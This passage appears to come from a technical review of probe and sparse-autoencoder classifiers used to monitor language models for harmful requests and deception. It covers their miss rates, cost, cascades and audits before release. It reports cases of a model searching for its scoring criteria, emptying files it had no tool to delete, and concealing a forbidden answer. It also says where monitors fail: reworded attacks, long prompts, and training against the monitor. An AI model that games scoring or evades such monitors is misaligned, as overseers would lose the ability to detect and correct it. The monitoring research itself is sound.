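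Some redistribution is normal, because attention brings information from an added sentence into the vectors of later words, and features for that sentence should become active there. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the added text in Pythia, the feature changes shrank to between 5% and 10% of their original size. A raw probe uses the same altered vectors, so its classifications could change too. These results therefore don't show which kind of classifier is more stable.

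For each prompt and type of change, Mei and Ma also selected up to 20 features that changed strongly and in a consistent direction across several altered versions. Restoring these features to their original values inside the classifier corrected about 72% of its errors on other altered versions. This locates the problem in a few features, but an operator can't make the same correction during live use without knowing the unaltered prompt. It would be more practical to include wrapped and reworded prompts when training the classifier and setting its threshold.

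Even on the unaltered test prompts, the classifiers missed 23.3% of harmful prompts on Gemma and 33.3% on Llama, with false-alarm rates of 7.3% and 6.0%. Those misses are a bigger problem than the verdicts that changed when prompts were altered. The six alterations were not meant to evade the classifiers, and an attacker who searches for wording that does could do more damage.

### A few very large activations

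Some metrics for evaluating a dictionary can fail to show what it leaves out. Language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector on certain tokens. These activations help create attention sinks, tokens that receive attention largely regardless of their meaning. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

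Suppose one direction holds 99% of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly, but misses 20% of everything else. Only 0.2% of the total variance is then unexplained, so the dictionary looks nearly complete. Delisle and Tan found an even larger discrepancy in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A dictionary with a high score can therefore still lack the concept an operator needs. When Delisle and Tan excluded the dominant direction, the typical unexplained share roughly doubled for Gemma Scope 2 but hardly changed for the original Gemma Scope.

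The dominant direction also distorts rankings of feature importance. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so it doesn't favor any one of the many ways to build a single direction. The vector (10, 0) can come from one feature along (1, 0), or from two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with an activation of 5. Removing one feature of that pair leaves (5, 5) or (5, −5), which can badly disrupt the model. Each of the two then looks very important, even though another training run might not produce it.

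Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became without them. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They address this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features with a match from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. It also worked for crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B, including one covering layers 12 and 16, where the share rose from about 3% to 93%.

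The remedy barely affected detection. When Delisle and Tan trained classifiers with 20 features on four text-classification tasks, the remedy changed each model's average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Massive activations are therefore a poor explanation for missed cases in general. They matter more to an operator who picks features to monitor by removing them one at a time, because that method can select features that only help rebuild the dominant direction.

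### Dictionaries that behave alike but differ inside

Two dictionaries can also perform equally well even if they learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. Two features counted as a strict match if they were paired both times and their cosine similarity was above 0.7 in both directions. The table shows the results for a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B.

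| Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Dictionaries trained on less text came close to the 500-million-token dictionary in reconstruction and in the accuracy of the best single-feature classifier. More data did not reliably reduce absorption, and the smaller runs often had less of it. Training on more text of the same kind is therefore not a reliable way to fix missed cases.

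The low match rates may partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier study in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers trained two SAEs on identical data. Both papers also cite evidence that unstable features tend to lie in groups whose combined span recurs across runs. This suggests that a second dictionary often divides the same information differently instead of losing it.

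An operator who replaces a dictionary can't reuse the old classifier's weights or feature list. The new classifier may have the same overall accuracy but miss different cases, so it needs its own recall test.

### Representing a behaviour and engaging in it

A feature can also be active on the concept its name describes and still fail as a monitor, because the operator wants to detect something else. A deception feature may be active when the model reads a story about a con artist, summarizes a fraud trial or writes dialogue for a liar. The model isn't deceiving the user in any of these cases. It might also give a user a false train time while no feature for the topic of deception is active. Checking the feature only on tokens the model writes would remove some false alarms, but not those from fiction it writes on request.

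The same feature may also be active both when a model represents a behaviour and when it engages in it, as with OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature. Such a feature can be causally important and still raise many false alarms on novels.

A feature associated with a behaviour may not drive it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied this on factual prompts and similar tasks, not deception. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the pattern was similar across four pairs of models and SAEs. Among removals that had an effect, predictions based on association got the direction of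 change right for 17% to 35%. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in activations, were right for 91% to 97%.

A monitor that relies on a symptom of a behaviour instead of its cause may miss the behaviour in new circumstances, where the symptom may no longer accompany it. To test a deception feature, an operator would need honest and deceptive answers about lying, and honest and deceptive answers about unrelated subjects. If the feature separates the answers by subject but not by honesty, it detects a topic. The deceptive answers about unrelated subjects matter most for measuring recall, but are the hardest to collect because someone has to establish that the model was deceiving the user and was not just mistaken.

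## Does reading several layers improve detection?

Reading several layers can improve detection, but the best evidence comes from raw probes. Crosscoder features outperformed single-layer SAE features in one set of tests, but it isn't clear that the extra layers were the reason.

### What a second layer could add

An operator who reads only one layer has to choose which one, and the best layer varies. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained raw probes to tell factual answers from made-up ones in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best layer was 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Mistral 7B and 18 in Qwen2.5 7B. The best layer can also differ between concepts, since features for single words tend to peak in earlier layers than features for phrases. With a crosscoder, the operator would not have to choose a layer for each new concept, although someone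 would still have to decide which layers the crosscoder covers.

Different layers may also hold different evidence. Suppose a probe's scores at one layer average 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUC is 0.92. If the operator averages its scores with those of an equally good probe at a second layer, the AUC rises to 0.98 when the two probes' errors are independent, but only to 0.93 when their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

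Neighboring layers probably contain much of the same information, because the residual stream carries most of its contents forward, so reading one later layer may be enough.

Crosscoders have a further handicap. A linear probe that reads several layers at once computes the score

$$s = \sum_\ell w^\ell \cdot a^\ell + b$$

where $a^\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$. A crosscoder computes each feature in the same way before it applies the ReLU. But a crosscoder, like an SAE, learns its weights without labels, and a direction that matters little for reconstruction can be the one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

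### Six tasks, one feature at a time

Demou and colleagues tested fmxcoders, their redesigned crosscoders, on six classification tasks. The tasks cover professions in biographies, news topics, human languages, programming languages and two properties of Amazon reviews, including sentiment. For each task, they picked the one feature that best separated the classes on training texts and measured its F1 score on other texts. The table gives the average over the six tasks, in percent.

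| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Fmxcoder, no masking | Fmxcoder, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than the SAE on three models. It had a small lead on GPT-2 Small, but that lead came from one task, identifying the language of a text, where the crosscoder scored 85.0 and the SAE scored 67.4. The SAE was slightly ahead over the other five tasks.

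Some of the standard crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. On news topics, its F1 was 33.9 on Pythia-410M and 33.5 on Pythia-1.4B. If the classes are balanced and F1 is averaged over both, a classifier that gives every text the same label scores 33.3. The best of 16,384 features should do better. The low scores may therefore reflect how well the crosscoders were trained, or how the features were selected, more than how well features that span layers work.

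The unmasked fmxcoder beat the SAE in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task. The results for Pythia-410M contradict the explanation that it did so because its features draw on more layers. The standard crosscoder and the unmasked fmxcoder have about the same functional coherence, yet the fmxcoder's F1 is 27 points higher. Masking the fmxcoder doubled its functional coherence but lowered its F1 by 6 points.

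Stronger masking lowered scores more, by up to 14 points at the settings that Demou and colleagues tried on Pythia-410M. In the simpler version of the fmxcoder, even standard masking removed nearly all of the advantage on the three larger models, leaving F1 scores between 65.4 and 65.8. Demou and colleagues explain that masking penalizes features tied to one layer. For some of these tasks, such a feature may be the best detector.

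Demou and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount a feature's activations on one class would have to shift to match its activations on the other. On Gemma 2 2B, this distance was more than 70 times as large for the unmasked fmxcoder as for the SAE. This ratio is weaker evidence of better detection than its size suggests, because the distance depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling a feature's activations and halving the length of its decoder vector doubles the distance, but leaves the reconstruction unchanged and separates the classes no better. Demou and colleagues did not fix the length of the decoder vectors, so scale could account for part of the difference.

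### One layer can give a similar gain

The SAE in this test is a weak baseline because it reads one fixed layer, which nobody chose for the task, and the classifier can use only one of its features. Koromilas and colleagues, whose SAE settings Demou and colleagues reused, also measured how much F1 rises when the classifier can use five features. They tested PolySAE, their SAE whose decoder can multiply features together, on the same six tasks. The next table combines the two sets of results, all for dictionaries with BatchTopK. The five-feature column is the one-feature score plus the reported gain.

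| Model | SAE, one feature | SAE, five features | PolySAE, one feature | Unmasked fmxcoder, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 77.4 | 69.4 | 81.9 |

Five features from an ordinary SAE do better than one fmxcoder feature on two of the models. The fmxcoder would presumably improve with five features too, but the comparison suggests that the original test partly measures how much of a concept a dictionary puts into a single feature, whereas an operator can usually use more than one.

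PolySAE reads only one layer and comes within about 3 points of the fmxcoder, in either direction, on every model except Gemma 2 2B. So changing the decoder can produce a gain of this size without extra layers. The fmxcoder is far ahead on Gemma, but the single-layer dictionaries there read a later layer than any the fmxcoder covers. Its lead may therefore come from reading more layers or from reading better ones.

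None of the six tasks involves harmful requests or deception, and the results include no raw probe, so they can't show whether an operator should replace a raw probe with a crosscoder.

### Raw probes on several layers

The strongest result in favor of reading many layers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probes read the activations from all the layers, joined into one vector. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around Anthropic's safeguards. With a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

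This task matters to operators, and Cunningham and colleagues later used a linear probe as the first check in a system designed for production. However, a probe that reads more layers also has more weights, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from evidence that a single layer lacks. Cunningham and colleagues did not compare the probes with SAE or crosscoder features.

Lee and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They trained a separate logistic regression for each layer and tried several ways of choosing or combining layers. They also tested a method from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), which learns how much attention to give each layer for each input. The table shows the average AUC over three models and three datasets.

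| What the probe reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| All layers, predictions averaged | 0.944 |
| Five best layers, predictions averaged | 0.954 |
| All layers, learned attention | 0.928 |

Using five layers was barely better than using one good layer. The five were usually adjacent, as expected if neighboring layers carry much the same information. Averaging all the layers was worse, since it gives a poor layer as much weight as a good one. A probe on joined activations can learn to ignore the poor layers, which may be one reason Anthropic's probe benefited from using all the layers.

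The main advantage of the five-layer average is that it doesn't require knowing the best layer in advance. Lee and colleagues scored each layer by repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest, then kept the top five. An operator can choose a single layer the same way. Using the middle layer avoids the search and lowers AUC by about 0.01, but the last layer is a poor default. Small differences in AUC can matter in use, since Lee and colleagues estimate that switching from the middle layer to the five-layer average removes 15% to 20% of false alarms when the detector catches 90% of made-up answers.

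These probes read prewritten answers rather than answers the model was generating. In a small pilot on Qwen2.5 7B, the direction that separated prewritten factual and false answers had an AUC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing. Operators who monitor a model's output should therefore use that output to train the probe and choose its layers.

Learned attention across layers did badly in this comparison, but the paper that proposed it, *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, reports better results. There, it was slightly worse on familiar data than probes that use attention over tokens at each layer, but significantly better under distribution shift. If that result holds up, reading several layers may help most where the training examples are least representative.

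Results for deception are mixed. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained raw probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant knowingly says something false. All the probes read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Two of the four designs score each layer separately and average the results, and the other two combine the layers before scoring. The researchers then used the probes to catch AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task alongside their assigned one.

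On Kimi K3, a large open model, the probes that combine layers had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for averaged linear probes and 0.94 for averaged small neural networks. On the other larger models, the AUCs of all four designs were within 0.05 of each other. The probes that combine layers also read many tokens, while the averaged ones read only one token, so combining layers may explain little of the lead on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues include no single-layer probe or feature classifier in their main comparison.

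### The comparison nobody has run

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have compared a crosscoder classifier with the best single-layer SAE, a raw probe at the best layer and a raw probe on all layers. Existing studies make parts of this comparison. Demou and colleagues compared crosscoders with SAEs, Cunningham and colleagues varied the number of layers for raw probes, and several groups compared SAEs with raw probes at one layer.

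Adding a classifier that reads the features of separate SAEs at all the layers would help show whether a crosscoder beats the best single SAE because it shares features between layers or only because it reads more of them. Dugan and colleagues built such a classifier, using four layers, for their AI-text detector.

| First classifier | Second classifier | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
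| Raw probe, all layers | Raw probe, best layer | the value of more layers |
| Crosscoder | SAEs at all layers | the value of shared features |
| Crosscoder | Best single-layer SAE | both of these together |
| Crosscoder | Raw probe, all layers | what the dictionary gains or loses |

All the classifiers should have the same labelled texts, pooling and number of tuning attempts. The researchers should choose the best layer on validation data, because choosing it on the test data would favor the single-layer methods. The raw probe on all layers needs its own penalty on large weights because it has 8 × 2,304 = 18,432 inputs for eight layers of Gemma 2 2B and can easily overfit a small training set.

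The dictionaries are harder to match, so the researchers should report results both for equal training compute and for equal numbers of features. They should also train each dictionary more than once.

The test texts should include deceptive behaviour by agents and harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The most useful measure for an operator would be the share of cases caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. The tasks also have to be hard enough that the best raw probe misses a fair number of cases, unlike DeepMind's test of harmful intent, where the raw probe was almost perfect.

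Researchers could run much of this experiment with the crosscoders and SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, without training a dictionary. Each feature in those crosscoders reads only one layer, so researchers could use them to test whether sharing features across layers helps detection, but not whether a feature detects more by combining evidence from several layers. To test that, they would have to train an acausal crosscoder on the same text.

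## What does it take to run a feature classifier as a monitor?

A feature classifier that reads one layer adds less than 2% to the computation of a language model with 8 billion weights. Checking its alarms can take more resources than running it, because harmful prompts are so rare that even an accurate classifier flags far more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

### The cost of each token

To classify a text, an operator needs only the dictionary's encoder. With 4,096-dimensional activations and 32,768 features, a full encoding multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by one weight per feature and adds up the products. That takes

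$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32{,}768 \approx 0.27 \text{ billion}$$

operations per token. The language model itself uses about two operations per weight, or 16 billion per token, plus some extra for attention over long texts.

| Detector | Operations per token | Share of the model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe, one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Raw probe, 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.002% |
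| 100 chosen features, one layer | 819,200 | 0.005% |
| Full dictionary, one layer | 0.27 billion | 1.7% |
| Full dictionaries, 32 layers | 8.6 billion | 54% |

An acausal crosscoder with 32,768 features over 32 layers also takes 8.6 billion operations, because its encoder has a separate matrix for every layer. A single-layer dictionary with about 1 million features takes the same number. Memory grows in the same proportion. At two bytes per weight, one layer's encoder matrix takes up 0.27 gigabytes and all 32 take up 8.6 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

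The compute required also depends on pooling. A classifier that uses only the last token of a 1,000-token prompt encodes one token, while one that uses maximum pooling must encode all 1,000.

These figures assume that the encoder computes each activation in one pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes this as an approximation to a slower search for the best combination of features. If each step of a search multiplied by the whole dictionary twice, 100 steps would take about 54 billion operations per token. That is more than three times the model's own computation and would be hard to justify on all traffic.

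### Computing only the features that matter

A classifier with 100 nonzero weights needs only 100 feature activations. Whether an operator can skip computing the other 32,668 depends on the dictionary's rule for which features are active.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, each feature has its own encoder weights and a fixed constant or threshold, so its activation doesn't depend on any other feature. If the classifier uses 100 features, the operator can keep those 100 rows of the encoder and delete the rest. The same is true of a BatchTopK dictionary that uses a fixed threshold after training. With ordinary TopK, a feature is active only if it ranks among the $k$ largest, so the operator has to compute all of them. The operator could instead use the values from before the ranking step, but would have to train the classifier on those values too.

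Deleting the other features makes an alarm harder to investigate, since one of them might explain it. The operator can avoid this by computing the chosen features on all traffic and the full dictionary only on flagged cases.

An acausal crosscoder also delays the monitor's result. It sums contributions from all its layers before applying the threshold, so a feature that reads layers 1 to 32 has no final activation until layer 32 has finished. The operator can keep a running total to avoid storing all the activations, but a large negative contribution from the last layer could still switch the feature off. A single-layer SAE at layer 16 produces its activations halfway through the forward pass, early enough to stop processing a prompt or change the activations at later layers. The delay matters little for a monitor that only decides whether to show the next token to the user, because the operator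 can hold that token back until the crosscoder has finished.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million prompts, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged prompts are harmful.

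In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. A balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in use. For half the alarms to be correct at 95% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or 1 in 10,500 harmless prompts.

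Such a low rate is also hard to verify. If a detector raises no alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could easily be 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. As a rule of thumb, zero alarms on $n$ harmless prompts rules out rates above $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so establishing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless prompts without an alarm. These prompts should come from real traffic, because prompts written for a benchmark may be easier to recognize as harmless.

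An operator also has to decide which mistakes matter most. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind made this choice for raw probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose thresholds that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

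### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger detector

Staged review reduces false alarms without running a compute-intensive detector on everything. A detector that needs little compute screens all the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one, often another language model.

In the example, the operator could lower the first detector's threshold so that it catches 99 of the 100 harmful prompts and flags 5% of the harmless ones. Only the flagged prompts, about 50,000, then go to the second detector. If that detector recognizes 96% of the harmful prompts it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, the system catches 95 harmful prompts with about 50 false alarms instead of 10,000. Real systems will do somewhat worse, because harmless prompts that fool the first detector are probably harder for the second one too.

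The first stage therefore needs high recall and can tolerate low precision. Single features often have high precision but low recall, so a raw probe or a classifier that combines many features is more suitable.

Anthropic's recent systems show how much compute a lightweight first stage can save. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People tried to get around each design, and the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

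| Design | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Raw probe, then the larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

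Almost all of the saving between the last two rows comes from the first stage. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one and ran on every exchange, while the larger one ran on about 10%. As a fraction of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange, the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passed only 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, for a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

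There is weaker evidence that the last design is also safer. At the previous design's rate, people would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be chance.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how often the last design would have refused traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. They used a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real conversations without acting on them. A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 per million. If only 100 per million were harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would have been mistakes.

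DeepMind's cascade relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends only the prompts in between to a language model. In Anthropic's design, a high score always sends the prompt to the larger classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. A mistaken high score from the probe is therefore less likely to block a user, but this design requires more checks.

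Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting a language model to classify the same text. When they passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash did better than Flash. The error bars were wide, so the saving is clearer than the reduction in error.

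A single-layer dictionary would take little enough compute to serve as the first stage. If the second detector used 16 billion operations per token and read 5.5% of traffic, it would average about 0.9 billion operations per token across all traffic, and a full dictionary encoding would add 0.27 billion. Running dictionaries on all 32 layers would add 8.6 billion, using up most of the compute saved by running the second detector on only part of the traffic. With one layer, an operator can choose between features and raw activations mainly by how well they detect harmful requests.

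### What developers run on live traffic

Both published systems use raw probes. DeepMind's findings informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system for biology also has two stages, and the first is a fast classifier that recognizes only the topic. Rakuten's filter for personal information remains the main published example of a deployed feature classifier.

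Live monitoring of a response adds a difficulty, because the system has to decide repeatedly while the model is still writing. One false alarm can end a harmless answer. Anthropic's probe therefore smooths its scores over neighboring tokens. At run time it keeps a moving average,

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the probe's score on token $t$ and $\alpha$ sets how quickly older scores fade. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold of 2.5, a single score of 4 after a run of zeros raises the average only to 2. A second 4 raises it to 3 and triggers an alarm. A feature classifier could smooth its scores in the same way, which would protect it from features that activate wrongly on isolated tokens.

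Operators can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by changing what the alarm triggers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that an alarm can either end the conversation or hand it to a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and acknowledges that they will block some harmless uses as a result.

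### Features in audits before release

Developers have been more open about using features to investigate a model before release. Such an audit can take days, and a person can discard false alarms before they affect any user. Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it later experimented with SAE features and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating that model's behaviour.

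The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the most detailed account. Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model and used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. It then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each feature's largest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

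The threshold alone would produce many alarms. If 50 features each independently flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 39% of transcripts would have at least one flag. Grouping and human review make this volume manageable, as the second stage does in a live system.

In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, the model had to delete files but had no tool for it, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it planned this. These cases show that features can direct reviewers to behaviour worth examining, but they are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how many similar transcripts the features missed.

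Missed cases matter when auditors draw conclusions from an inactive feature. In one episode, a search returned an answer that the model had been told not to look up. No concerning features were active during the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had found the answer by accident. That may be right, but the evidence is weak without a measured recall for those features. The features that became active afterward, as the model concealed what it had seen, are better evidence because reviewers could compare them with the model's written reasoning.

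An active feature is also a poor guide to how an operator should intervene. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code in a transcript where the model was searching for login credentials, the model often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also made the model search less, because it tried ordinary methods instead.

By September 2026, Anthropic's published method had changed. The white-box audit of Mythos 5.1 uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into a written explanation. The explanation can describe a situation that has no feature of its own, but it may include details that the activations don't contain. Anthropic may still use SAE features in work that the card does not describe.

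### Keeping the monitor accurate

A raw probe depends on one model's activations, so an operator should retest it after every update and will usually have to retrain it. A feature classifier also depends on the dictionary. If the old dictionary no longer reconstructs the new model's activations well, the operator has to train another one, which takes far more computation than fitting a probe, especially for a crosscoder. The new dictionary may contain different features, as Ghosh and colleagues found, so the operator also has to describe them and refit the classifier.

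A feature's role may change even if the dictionary still works. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often shifted during the later stages of training. A feature that once accompanied a behaviour may therefore become a less reliable sign of it.

Rakuten's design avoids some of this work by reading activations from a separate small model, which can stay the same when the main model changes. However, every message requires a full pass through the small model, and the design can't provide information found only in the main model's activations, such as whether that model is concealing something.

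Changes in what users send can break a detector even when the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that were mostly computer code and often close to a million tokens long. Except where noted in the table, they had trained the probes without long prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
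| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention pooling | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Highest single-token scores | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over ten neighboring tokens | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging scores across a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. Taking the highest scores has the same weakness on long texts as maximum pooling of features. Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but took 22 times the resources. Averaging scores over short stretches and taking the highest average did nearly as well without that training.

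The probe in the last row still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. An operator who relies on a probe should therefore add new kinds of attack to its training data as they appear.

There may be few confirmed attacks to refit the classifier on, but *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives some reason to think that refitting can still work. Giving errors on the rare class more weight worked better than sampling that class more often, for both raw probes and SAE probes.

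Operators can track false alarms by reviewing what the monitor flags, but misses are harder to find. In the earlier example with a single detector, only 5 of about 990,000 unflagged prompts were harmful, so a reviewer reading unflagged prompts at random would find one in every 198,000 on average. Regular tests with newly written attacks are a more practical way to measure recall. A sudden change in the share of traffic flagged is also a useful warning that the inputs or the model have changed.

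Training a model against its monitor can also weaken the monitor, because the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing the monitored behaviour. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, although it sometimes fixed problems in training that the features had helped it find.
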